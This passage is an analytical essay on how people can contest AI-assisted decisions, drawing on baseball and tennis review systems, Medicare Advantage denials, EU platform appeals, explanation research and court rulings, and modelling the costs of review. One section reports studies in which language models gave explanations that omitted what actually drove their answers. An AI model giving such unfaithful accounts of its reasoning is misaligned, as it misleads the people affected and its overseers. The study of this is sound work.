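MLB could have let the machine call every pitch, as South Korea's professional league has done since 2024. MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, said a key reason it didn't was that players strongly preferred challenges. He added that the challenge format preserved the umpire's role and the pace of the game while letting players correct a missed call at an important moment. These reasons are mostly about what people enjoy in a sport, and a benefits agency can't justify uncertainty in its decisions on the grounds that claimants enjoy it.

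### Tennis, where the machine's call is final

From 2006, tennis players at major tournaments could ask the Hawk-Eye camera system to review a line judge's call. The number of unsuccessful challenges allowed per set was limited, eventually to three. Generally, around 30 percent of challenges succeeded. Most leading tournaments now use an electronic system for every line call, and players can't appeal. The men's tour adopted this at all its events in 2025, saying it would make calls more accurate and more consistent between tournaments. Wimbledon dropped its line judges the same year for similar reasons.

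Finality makes good sense in tennis. The machine once used to review calls on appeal now makes the first call, so an appeal would only consult it again. Tennis is a poor model for the claimant's case mainly because she has a letter to submit as evidence, while a player has nothing similar.

Even in tennis, a machine can fail in a way that a person on the spot notices, so a rule that the machine's call is final still needs someone who can check whether it made one. At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator mistakenly switched off the system on part of Centre Court, and it missed a ball that had landed well out. The umpire told the players to replay the point, although the player who should have won it protested. The tournament apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand.

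### Treatment denials in Medicare Advantage

There is no direct record of whether an insurer was right to refuse to cover a treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover about 33 million people within Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people and some people with disabilities. Patients need the insurer's approval in advance for some treatments, which is called prior authorisation. The health policy organisation KFF analyses official figures on these decisions in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (KFF, 2026).

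In 2024 insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7 percent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of those denials and left the other 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials, or about 380,000, which is 9 percent of all denials.

The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't, so the 80.7 percent reversal rate can't be applied to all 4.1 million denials. KFF also warns that some reversals may have happened because the first request lacked the required documents. But insurers were reviewing their own decisions and had to pay for the treatment whenever they changed one, so they had little reason to be too generous. The high reversal rate suggests that many patients waited for care that the insurer could have approved sooner with the right information.

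The rates also differ widely between insurers. Kaiser's members appealed 1.6 percent of denials and won 51.0 percent of their appeals, while Centene's members won 95.5 percent of theirs. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself and which requires prior authorisation for far fewer services, patients and providers appealed 6.4 percent of denials in 2022 and won 28.7 percent of first-level appeals. The figures don't show whether traditional Medicare made better decisions or just overturned fewer of its wrong ones on appeal.

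Insurers report how many requests they deny and how appeals end, but the data don't separate decisions made with AI from those made without it. The 80.7 percent reversal rate is therefore evidence about Medicare Advantage insurers, not about the accuracy of AI.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers. They alleged that it violated its insurance agreements by using nH Predict, a tool developed by a UnitedHealth subsidiary, to deny care. The tool estimates how much care patients will need after they leave hospital. The families put its error rate at 90 percent, but that figure was the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also said that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, far below the 11.5 percent in KFF's analysis. If that is right, the appeals show very little about the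 other 99.8 percent.

Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the company says nH Predict is a guide for planning care and isn't used to make coverage decisions. However, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the days the algorithm projected. If STAT's report is accurate, employees made the final decisions but had little freedom to depart from the algorithm's projections.

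No court has yet decided who is right. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the families' request for internal documents (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). It granted six of the seven categories at least in part, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The judge has not yet certified the case as a class action, and a May order gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence on that question (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The documents may show how often employees departed from the tool's projections, which would be much better evidence about the tool than the reversal rate.

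### Posts and accounts in the European Union

Social media companies handle far more appeals than any insurer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users whose post or account has been restricted can complain to the platform and also take the dispute to a certified independent body. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems since the law took effect, and platforms have reversed 30 percent of them, or nearly 50 million (Pingen, 2026, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*).

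These figures show that appeals can correct very many mistakes when appealing takes a few clicks. They don't show that platforms get 30 percent of decisions wrong, for the same reason as in baseball. "Wrong" also means something different here. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99 percent of their moderation decisions on their own terms, not the law. When a platform reverses one of these decisions, it is usually correcting its interpretation of its rules, which doesn't help a user who thinks the rule itself is bad.

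Platforms use software for much of this work, and the law requires them to tell users when they do. They could therefore publish separate reversal rates for automated and human decisions, but the Commission's total combines the two.

The independent bodies handle far fewer cases. They reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first ten months, of which about 3,300 were within its remit (The Sun, *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*). In the year to March 2026, when it also accepted disputes about YouTube, Pinterest and Threads, it disagreed with 65 percent of the removals it reviewed under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services (Appeals Centre Europe, *Transparency Report*, 2026).

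People who take a dispute to an outside body are an even more self-selected group than those who click a button, so 65 percent is not an error rate either. The body also often lacks the evidence it needs. Appeals Centre Europe complains that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to send the content at issue. YouTube replied that the centre lacked adequate privacy safeguards for users' data. If an outside body ruled for the user whenever a platform sent nothing, its reversal rate would mostly measure how well platforms cooperated. According to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, platforms, regulators and the dispute bodies are discussing common standards that might solve the problem.

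### Who appeals and who doesn't

One argument for making decisions final is that people have unequal access to appeals. Data on how appeal rates vary with income, education and language would help test this, but Medicare Advantage insurers report totals for whole contracts, not the characteristics of individual patients. The Commission's total of 165 million appeals isn't broken down by who made them either.

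The available figures show that how often people appeal depends on much more than whether they have the right to. All Medicare Advantage members have that right, yet CVS Health's members appealed 19.9 percent of denials, about twelve times the share at Kaiser. Part of the gap may come from Kaiser's unusual structure. It works with its own medical group and generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle disagreements before anyone issues a denial. The share of denials appealed across all the insurers also rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.5 percent in 2024.

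Appeals Centre Europe received disputes from every EU country about content in more than 50 languages. The largest number of eligible disputes came from Poland, followed by France and Italy, TechBuzz Ireland reports in *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Population alone doesn't explain this ranking, since France has almost twice as many people as Poland, and Germany, which has more than either, wasn't in the top three. Poles might use the covered platforms differently, have more posts removed or be more likely to have heard of the centre, which called dispute bodies Europe's "best-kept secret".

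Evidence of inequality is clearer in US property tax, where officials estimate the values of many homes at once and owners can appeal. In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) found that Black and Hispanic residents paid 10 to 13 percent more tax for the same public services. Racial differences in appeal rates and outcomes contributed to the gap. All owners had the same right to appeal, so an equal formal right can leave an unfair system in place or make it worse.

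Some people are better placed to appeal than others, even among professional athletes. Catchers won 59 percent of their challenges in 2026, batters 49 percent and pitchers 40 percent. A catcher sees the pitch from directly behind the plate, while a batter has to judge it from the side. Money and education have little to do with the difference. Claimants who can see the record the agency used have a similar advantage over those who are told only that their claim was refused.

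### Whether anyone learns from a successful appeal

When the claimant wins, the agency learns that a former employer's record was out of date. Other people may have lost their rent money because of the same fault and never appealed. Their outcome depends on whether the agency looks for them, and Robodebt showed that a government can lose many cases without changing how it treats everyone else.

Medicare Advantage insurers show little sign of learning from appeals. They reversed more than 80 percent of appealed denials in every year from 2019 to 2024, and they denied about the same share of requests in 2024 as in 2022. This doesn't prove that they ignored the results, because an insurer could fix one kind of mistake and still lose appeals about the rest. But each denial that nobody appeals saves the insurer money, and an insurer that ends up paying for only 9 percent of what it denied has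 no strong financial reason to change.

Umpires have a strong reason to learn from their mistakes, since the stadium sees them on a screen. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) found that after the machine changed a ball to a strike, umpires became more likely to call strikes near the same edge of the zone for the rest of that game. Lee and colleagues found no sign of this at the start of the umpire's next game, though they couldn't rule out a small effect.

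Over the whole season, however, umpires' calls moved closer to the machine's. Umpires got 19.9 percent of calls wrong on fastballs near the edge of the zone in 2026, down from an average of 27.1 percent between 2015 and 2025. Star batters had been getting more favourable calls than other batters, and that gap also narrowed. If the possibility of review caused these changes, it helped players who never challenged a call. But the league introduced its new definition of the strike zone at the same time, so Lee and colleagues don't attribute the changes to challenges alone.

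Nearly all of the improvement came from umpires calling far fewer strikes on pitches outside the zone, a mistake that favours pitchers. For fastballs just outside the zone, the rate of these mistakes fell from 41.9 to 25.0 percent. Mistakes in the batter's favour stayed at about 15 percent, and for the changeup, a slower pitch, they rose from 13.3 to 18.1 percent. Some pitchers believe umpires now call a ball when in doubt and leave it to the pitching team to object. Lee and colleagues cite a similar finding from tennis, where Hawk-Eye reviews reduced mistakes on close calls but also made officials more inclined to call balls in.

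In baseball both sides can challenge a call, which limits how far such a shift can go. At the benefits agency, only people who have lost out will appeal. An agency that learned only from appeals would therefore find out about wrong refusals but not wrong approvals, and its staff or software might gradually become too generous. The agency may be willing to accept that, but it should know it is happening.

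Learning from appeals can also favour the people who appeal. If the agency retrains its AI on the results, and almost all the appeals come from fluent English speakers, the system will get better at avoiding mistakes in their files but may keep misreading documents from claimants who speak other languages. To help those claimants, the agency would have to search for similar cases whenever an appeal succeeds, which software makes much easier.

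Outside reviewers may be better placed to notice patterns because they see disputes about several deployers. Appeals Centre Europe says its work is starting to reveal flaws in how platforms apply their policies. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work for another such body, want better ways to feed these decisions back to the platforms. Until those exist, a user who wins may get one post restored while the platform goes on removing others like it.

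### What would show how well appeals correct AI

The figures from insurance and social media show only that many first decisions are reversed on review, and that in Medicare Advantage most people never ask for one. Estimating how many mistakes appeals miss requires checking decisions that nobody challenged. Baseball Savant does this for baseball by counting the wrong calls that players let pass as well as those they overturned.

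An insurer could get something similar by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of unappealed denials, with permission to ask for missing documents. The result would greatly affect the estimate of what share of mistakes appeals correct. Suppose every reversal in 2024 corrected a real mistake. Appeals then corrected about half of all mistakes if 10 percent of the 3.6 million unappealed denials were also wrong, but only about a quarter if 30 percent were.

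To judge AI in particular, organizations that use it would also have to record whether software made each decision, recommended it or played no part, which version they used, and why each reversal happened, since a missing document and a faulty prediction call for different remedies. Even then, a simple comparison of reversal rates could mislead. If an insurer lets software handle routine requests and gives the difficult ones to doctors, appeals may overturn a larger share of the doctors' decisions even if the doctors are better at deciding.

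Medicare is unusually well placed to collect such data. In January 2026 it began requiring prior authorisation for certain services in six states, partly to test the use of AI in reviewing requests. It could randomly assign similar requests to reviewers with and without the AI, then check a sample of denials from both groups, including those that no one appealed.

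## What a person must know to challenge a decision

Someone who knows only that an agency refused her benefits claim has little to put on an appeal form. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) divides an ideal challenge into six steps. A person discovers a harmful decision, gets an explanation, considers whether to object, argues against the decision, hears the other side's justification and receives a ruling. The claimant needs different information at each step.

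### The claimant's challenge, step by step

A woman who has claimed help with her rent will notice that the money hasn't arrived, but she may not know that an AI system refused her claim. She may assume that a caseworker weighed her circumstances and conclude that she has nothing to add. Knowing that software took her income from employers' records would give her some idea where to look for a mistake. Some legislatures, including Colorado's, have written rules about telling people when AI is involved in a decision about them.

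Next, the claimant needs to know the grounds for the decision. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes what Australian administrative law offers people who dispute a government decision. Best practice is to warn them of a likely refusal and let them respond before it happens. Afterwards, they can request a statement of reasons, which should contain the findings on important facts, the evidence for those findings and the reasons for the decision. In her case, the finding is that she earns $2,600, the evidence is the employers' records, and the reason is that her earnings exceed the $2,000 limit.

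Suppose the agency tells her only that her income is too high. She knows she earns $1,700, so she sends payslips from her current job. They won't help, because the agency already accepts that she earns $1,700 there. Unless she knows about the extra $900, she won't think to send the letter that ended her second job.

To decide whether she has a case, she also needs to know why the agency thinks its decision is acceptable. Diakopoulos distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which appeals to a law, policy or principle. A bank might explain that it refused a loan because the applicant's debts were too high for her income, and justify the refusal by its policy of not lending people more than they can afford. If the claimant's $900 had been a one-time payment of back wages, the agency's explanation would be accurate, so she would have to challenge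 its justification, and for that she would need the agency's definition of income.

Then she has to know where to send her argument, by when and in what form. Lyons and colleagues cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others didn't expect a reply.

Finally, she needs an answer that responds to what her letter says. If the agency replies only that it has reviewed the case and the decision stands, she can't tell whether anyone read the letter, or what to dispute before a tribunal. The Amsterdam hosts who wanted to talk to an official had a similar concern. Diakopoulos cites research on dozens of real disputes in which operators of AI systems denied responsibility, withheld information, blamed their staff or stalled. Knowing what to ask doesn't help much against such an operator unless a court or regulator can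 make it reply.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a person's data that would have changed the result, such as "had your income been $5,000 higher, we would have approved the loan". Researchers like these explanations because software can generate them with little computation and without examining the inside of the model, and because almost anyone can understand them.

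Suppose the benefits agency replaces its income limit with a rule that it pays anyone whose rent is at least 40 percent of their income. The claimant's rent is $900. The system divides $900 by $2,600, gets about 35 percent and refuses her. Two counterfactuals are true:

- Had her income been $2,250 or less, the agency would have approved her claim, because $900 is 40 percent of $2,250.
- Had her rent been $1,040 or more, the agency would have approved her claim, because $1,040 is 40 percent of $2,600.

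The income counterfactual exposes the mistake, since she earns far less than $2,250. The rent counterfactual would only make her think that her rent is too low. Software usually picks the counterfactual with the smallest change, but which one is smallest depends on how the designers measure change. The rent counterfactual is smaller in dollars ($140 against $350), while the income counterfactual is smaller in percentages (13 percent against 16). Whether she finds the mistake could therefore depend on a technical choice that the designers made without considering mistakes.

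If the record were right, she could learn from either sentence how to qualify next time, although the second would require moving to a more expensive flat. But neither shows whether the refusal was correct, because both would also be true of a neighbour who pays the same rent and really does earn $2,600.

Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because its record of the applicant's debts or income is wrong. They point out that the bank could show her the record and ask her to confirm it. This takes less work than producing a sophisticated explanation and is much more likely to reveal the error.

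Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing discrimination. If an employer's system would have given a rejected applicant an interview had he been white, he has strong grounds for complaint. But he needs that particular counterfactual, and an employer that chooses which ones to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones. Combinations of characteristics also need checking, because a system might favour white men while treating white people and men fairly as separate groups. Three yes-or-no characteristics give 7 combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

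Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and some statistics. They use the example of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. It would have helped him to learn that a better test score would have got him an interview, but he would still have had to connect the score to his disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect his work. An applicant without advice might not think to do either.

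### Two formal accounts of contestability

In May 2026 Freiesleben and colleagues published definitions that separate several ways in which a decision can be wrong. In their main example, a lender wants to approve people who will repay. Let y be 1 if a borrower would repay and 0 if not. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with characteristics x repays, and let τ be the probability above which the lender has decided to lend. The lender doesn't know p(x), so it uses a model's estimate, p̂, and applies it to its own record of the borrower, x̃, which may contain errors. This gives three decisions:

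- The normatively correct decision is to approve if y = 1.
- The epistemically correct decision is to approve if p(x) > τ.
- The actual decision is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

A borrower can contest the actual decision on normative grounds if it differs from the first, and on epistemic grounds (grounds of knowledge) if it differs from the second. Suppose the lender requires a 50 percent chance of repayment and refuses her because people like her repay 40 percent of the time. If she would have repaid, the refusal was wrong about her even though it was right given what the lender could know.

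The paper's main negative result is that common explanations of AI decisions don't prove either kind of error. In one example, a model trained on German credit data refused an applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted the same applicant for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money shouldn't make anyone a safer borrower, so if both requests deserve the same answer, the model must be wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct. The paper also proves similar limits for LIME, which estimates how each characteristic pushes the result up or down, and for Anchors, which finds conditions that are nearly always enough to produce the result.

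They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. One is an error in the person's record that would change the result if corrected. To find such an error, people would need to see their data and try corrected values in the model.

Another is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about a particular person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the chance of getting a wrong decision from such a model is at least

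min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve the claimant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 of them are wrong, whichever answer is right. This is a good reason to look at her case more closely, but it seems a weak reason to reverse the decision, since the agency can reply that most of the models would also refuse her.

The third kind is evidence that the model never considered, such as the drafts of an essay that a student is accused of writing with AI. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that having more information does not increase the average number of mistakes if the decision-maker makes the best possible use of it. A traditional credit model can't use a document it wasn't designed for, so the borrower has to persuade a person. A language model can read the document, but it may not make the best possible use of it.

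In August 2026, Huang and Grote proposed a lower standard. They define a decision as contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review, even if it is not enough to overturn the decision. The right counterfactual can meet this standard, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should make the deployer reverse its decision. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Huang and Grote find counterfactuals most useful in cases of discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave out of their analysis.

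They differ more over the deployer's motives. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the deployer's aims, assuming that a lender wants to lend to people who will repay. Huang and Grote expect the deployer to have reasons for hiding its mistakes. The lower standard suits the start of the claimant's challenge because the agency holds the records and the model, and she can't be expected to prove her case before anyone has looked at them.

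*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader definition that also covers influence over a system's future decisions. It requires explanations that each affected person can act on with their own abilities and resources. This rightly rules out handing the claimant a page of equations. But the paper's formula for a system's overall contestability also gives a higher score when a larger share of challengers succeed, so an agency could raise its score by discouraging everyone without an excellent case.

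### Decisions built from arguments

Some researchers propose making decisions easier to challenge by building them from explicit arguments. In these systems, each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1, and other arguments support or attack it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to calculate the result. One of them, DF-QuAD, subtracts the weighted strength of the argument against a conclusion from that of the argument for it, when there is one on each side. The conclusion's strength then moves by that fraction of the distance towards 1 if the difference is positive, or towards 0 if it is negative.

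Suppose "approve the claim" starts at 0.5, and the agency approves anything that ends above 0.5. The claimant's high rent supports approval with a weighted strength of 0.4, and her recorded income attacks it with 0.8. Support minus attack is −0.4, so approval falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. She then submits the letter about her second job. The letter attacks the income argument with a strength of 0.75, which reduces that argument's strength to 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2. Support minus attack is now +0.2, so approval rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

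| | Rent (for) | Income (against) | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before her letter | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| After her letter | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No letter, but income counts a quarter as much | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last row shows another way to change the result, which Yin and colleagues study. Their algorithm adjusts the weights of the reasons until the conclusion reaches a chosen strength. This works well for film recommendations, where users can decide how much the acting matters to them. But the claimant isn't entitled to decide how much income matters to a benefits agency. The algorithm can also find weights for any desired result, so finding them doesn't show that they are fair. Yin and colleagues tested it on artificial examples, not on real decisions about people.

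Such a system lets her see which argument her letter has to defeat. But someone still has to choose the numbers. If a language model reads the file and gives the income argument a strength of 0.8, she may have no way to find out why it wasn't 0.5.

### When a language model gives the reasons

When a language model writes a refusal letter, the reasons in the letter may not be what caused the refusal. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A on the next question, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Later models that reason at length before answering had a similar problem. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint slipped into a question, it acknowledged the hint only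 about a quarter of the time.

Suppose the agency's model has learned to refuse people from a certain neighbourhood, but the explanation it generates for one claimant is that her income is too high. She proves that it isn't, and the model refuses her again with a different explanation. She could keep disproving these explanations for a long time without ever disputing the real cause.

The agency can test a stated reason by changing the income in her file to $1,700 and running the case again, several times if the model's answers vary. If the refusals continue, her recorded income can't be the whole explanation. A stated reason has some value even when it didn't cause the decision, because a tribunal can hold the agency to it. If the agency's only justification is a false statement about her income, the agency should lose.

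### Secret scores for Houston's teachers

Teachers in Houston, Texas, could lose their jobs over scores they had no way to check. From 2011, their school district used EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. It compared the growth in their students' test scores with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. According to Education Week (2017), the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers.

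SAS kept its source code secret from both the teachers and the district, and the district didn't check the scores it received. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores even with much more access than a teacher would get. The district had also told teachers that it wouldn't promptly correct a score it knew was wrong, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The judge noted that a teacher therefore couldn't verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

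The judge relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't have their urine retested because the samples no longer existed. The judge held that the teachers likewise needed a chance to check the accuracy of their scores, and let their due process claim go forward. SAS could keep its secrets, but the district couldn't base such decisions on secret algorithms if that denied teachers due process.

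The ruling did not require the scores to measure teaching well. The judge rejected the claim that using them was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The ruling was also not a final victory, and the two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement would in practice end dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the court's standards.

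### A refused phone contract in Austria

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. It told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

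In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be clear enough for her to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

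Freiesleben and colleagues' results suggest that a counterfactual alone would often leave the benefits claimant unable to show that the decision was wrong. But the judges also pointed out that EU law separately entitles people to see their personal data and check that it is correct. If she had a right to both the counterfactual and her data, she could find the $900 in her record and use the counterfactual to show that it had changed the decision.

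The Houston teachers needed formulas and other people's data, while the EU judges thought a formula would tell the customer too little. Both views make sense, because the customer needs an explanation she can understand and somebody else needs enough detail to check that it is true. Her explanation needed checking, since what the agency had told her didn't match the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula and a list of scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, but the EU judges didn't give her an automatic right to either.

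The judges stopped companies from deciding for themselves what counts as a secret. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, and the judges ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

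### Gaming and trade secrets

Deployers object that people will use disclosures to cheat. Huang and Grote take this objection seriously and add that disclosure could increase inequality, because privileged people are usually better at adjusting their behaviour to suit a model. If the German lender revealed that it approves a request for 1,382 but rejects one for 1,344, borrowers would ask for a little more without being any more likely to repay.

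That lender's problem is its model, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately allowed to overfit its training data. The model was right about 68 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent if it had approved everyone. When a small, meaningless change to an application reverses the result, secrecy protects the lender but also hides a bad model. If the model relies on something that matters, such as whether the borrower has paid off other debts, people who act on the disclosure become better borrowers.

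The objection is much stronger for fraud detection. If a benefits agency publishes the exact patterns that trigger an investigation, fraudsters will avoid them. But the agency can tell an accused claimant which payments it thinks she concealed, and what evidence it has, without publishing those patterns. She doesn't need to know why the software flagged her file to answer the accusation.

Letting people question a model also puts the deployer at risk, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model. If a system's only secret were an income limit between $0 and $8,192, a person could find it to the nearest dollar with 13 yes-or-no questions by halving the range each time. A realistic model would take far more questions, and Huang and Grote would limit how many people can ask, to protect both the model and the personal data its answers might reveal. A limit per person works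 less well if hundreds of applicants share their answers. The agency could instead have a case worker or regulator run the tests, which would keep the model private but require the claimant to trust whoever ran them.

Disclosing the claimant's own file is much easier to justify. Telling her that the agency has recorded $900 in income from a job she left in the spring reveals nothing useful about the model and gives her no new way to cheat.

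## What review costs and when it is worth paying for

Showing a claimant her file costs a benefits agency very little. Reconsidering a decision to refuse her claim takes staff time, and an agency with a fixed budget may have to pay for that time by cutting rent support.

### The balancing test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*

The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in 1976. The Social Security Administration had stopped a man named Eldridge's disability benefits after deciding from medical evidence that he was no longer disabled. He had disputed the tentative decision by letter and could have had a hearing afterwards. He sued for a hearing before the payments stopped, like the one *Goldberg v. Kelly* guaranteed to people on welfare, and lost. The Court weighed three things:

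- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of more procedure

The Court reasoned that Eldridge's interest was weaker than that of the people in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits don't depend on need and he would get back pay if he won later. Disability decisions rest mostly on doctors' written reports, so a hearing would prevent few mistakes. Hearings would also be expensive, and the Court warned that the money "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving". The Court added that cost alone could not settle the question.

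Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture and were sleeping in one bed. This didn't change the result, because the majority judged the procedure by how it worked in most cases.

The rent claimant's interest is closer to that of the people in *Goldberg*, since rent support goes to people who need it. But her dispute is about one letter, which an official can read without a hearing, so the test probably favours a quick written review. The test doesn't say how much weight each factor should get, so two judges could agree on every fact and still disagree about the result. The facts can also be disputed. In Eldridge's case, the two sides put the reversal rate anywhere from 3.3 to 58.6 percent, depending on what they counted.

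### Why the losing side starts the appeal

The economist Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals let society use what litigants know about mistakes in their own cases. Appeals are also cheap because the higher tribunal hears only some of the cases, so they can be a better investment than improving every first decision. Shavell (1995) adds that this knowledge of mistakes explains why disappointed litigants start appeals, rather than the higher tribunal choosing which cases to reopen.

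The argument depends on people who were wrongly refused being more likely to appeal than people who were rightly refused. The reviewer doesn't have to treat an appeal as evidence of a mistake. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996) defends a model in which appeal judges consider only what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. If reviewers did treat appeals as evidence, more people with weak cases would appeal, and an appeal would soon be only weak evidence of a mistake.

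### A simple model

The value of review depends on nine quantities. All the values in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Adverse decisions | 10,000 |
| p | Share of them that are wrong | 10% |
| u | Uptake among people wrongly refused | 20% |
| v | Uptake among people rightly refused | 5% |
| r | Chance that a review corrects a wrong refusal | 80% |
| f | Chance that a review reverses a right one | 5% |
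| L | Harm from a wrongful refusal | $5,000 |
| M | Harm from a mistaken reversal | $5,000 |
| c | Cost of a review | $200 |

The net value of review is the harm it prevents, minus the harm it causes, minus its cost:

A[p·u·r·L − (1−p)·v·f·M − (p·u + (1−p)·v)·c]

With these values, the agency conducts 650 reviews, 200 for people it wrongly refused and 450 for people it rightly refused. Reviewers correct 160 mistakes, which is worth $800,000. They also make 22 or 23 new ones, which do $112,500 of harm, and their work costs $130,000, leaving a net gain of $557,500. But 840 of the 1,000 wrong refusals still stand, 800 of them because the people refused didn't appeal.

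If the AI improves until only 1 percent of its refusals are wrong, the agency conducts 515 reviews, 20 of them for people the AI wrongly refused. Reviewers correct 16 mistakes and make about 25 new ones, for a net loss of $146,750. Review breaks even when about 2.9 percent of refusals are wrong.

The knowledge Shavell attributes to litigants greatly affects the value of review. When 10 percent of refusals are wrong, the average appeal produces a net gain of $858. If the same reviewers picked refusals at random, each review would produce an average net loss of $25, because only 10 percent of those refusals would be wrong, compared with 31 percent of the appealed ones. An agency that persuaded another 200 wrongly refused people to appeal would add $760,000 to the net gain, more than all its existing appeals produce.

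Higher stakes lower the break-even point, but only so far.

| Harm from either kind of mistake (L = M) | Share of refusals that must be wrong for review to break even |
|---|---|
| $250 | 100% |
| $500 | 22% |
| $1,000 | 9.4% |
| $5,000 | 2.9% |
| $50,000 | 1.7% |

As the stakes rise, the $200 for a review matters less, but reviewers' own mistakes do more harm. With these reviewers, the break-even point can't fall below about 1.5 percent if a wrongful refusal and a mistaken reversal do equal harm (L = M). If a wrongful refusal does $50,000 of harm and a mistaken reversal still does only $5,000, it falls to about 0.3 percent. That difference in harm may be realistic for rent support, where someone wrongly refused can lose her home, while a mistaken approval costs the agency some rent money. That money also isn't destroyed, since somebody receives it.

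### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out the value of being heard, which may matter to people even when it can't change the result. It also leaves out the effect of possible appeals on first decisions. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of appeal leads adjudicators to decide better, and that this costs little when they decide well enough to prevent the appeal. With AI decisions, the threat might influence the agency that buys the software, though not the software itself. But an agency might also test its system less carefully because it expects appeals to catch the mistakes.

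Fixing the system could matter more than either. Suppose that in the 1 percent example, the agency learns from one successful appeal that outdated job records caused 40 of the 84 remaining wrong refusals. Correcting those 40 as well would prevent another $200,000 of harm and turn the loss of $146,750 into a gain of $53,250.

Delay makes review less valuable. Eldridge would have waited more than a year for a hearing and a decision, and a claimant who wins her appeal after a year may already have been evicted. Counting her case as a corrected mistake in a model overstates how much the review helped her.

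The formula also adds up everyone's gains and losses, while a deployer considers mostly its own. An insurer pays for reviews and for the treatments it approves on appeal, but the patient suffers most of the harm from a wrongful denial. Review may therefore never be worth its cost to the insurer, however many of its denials are wrong. Where the law requires review only as far as it is "commercially reasonable", as in Colorado, the extent of that duty depends a great deal on whose gains and losses count.

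### Official cost estimates

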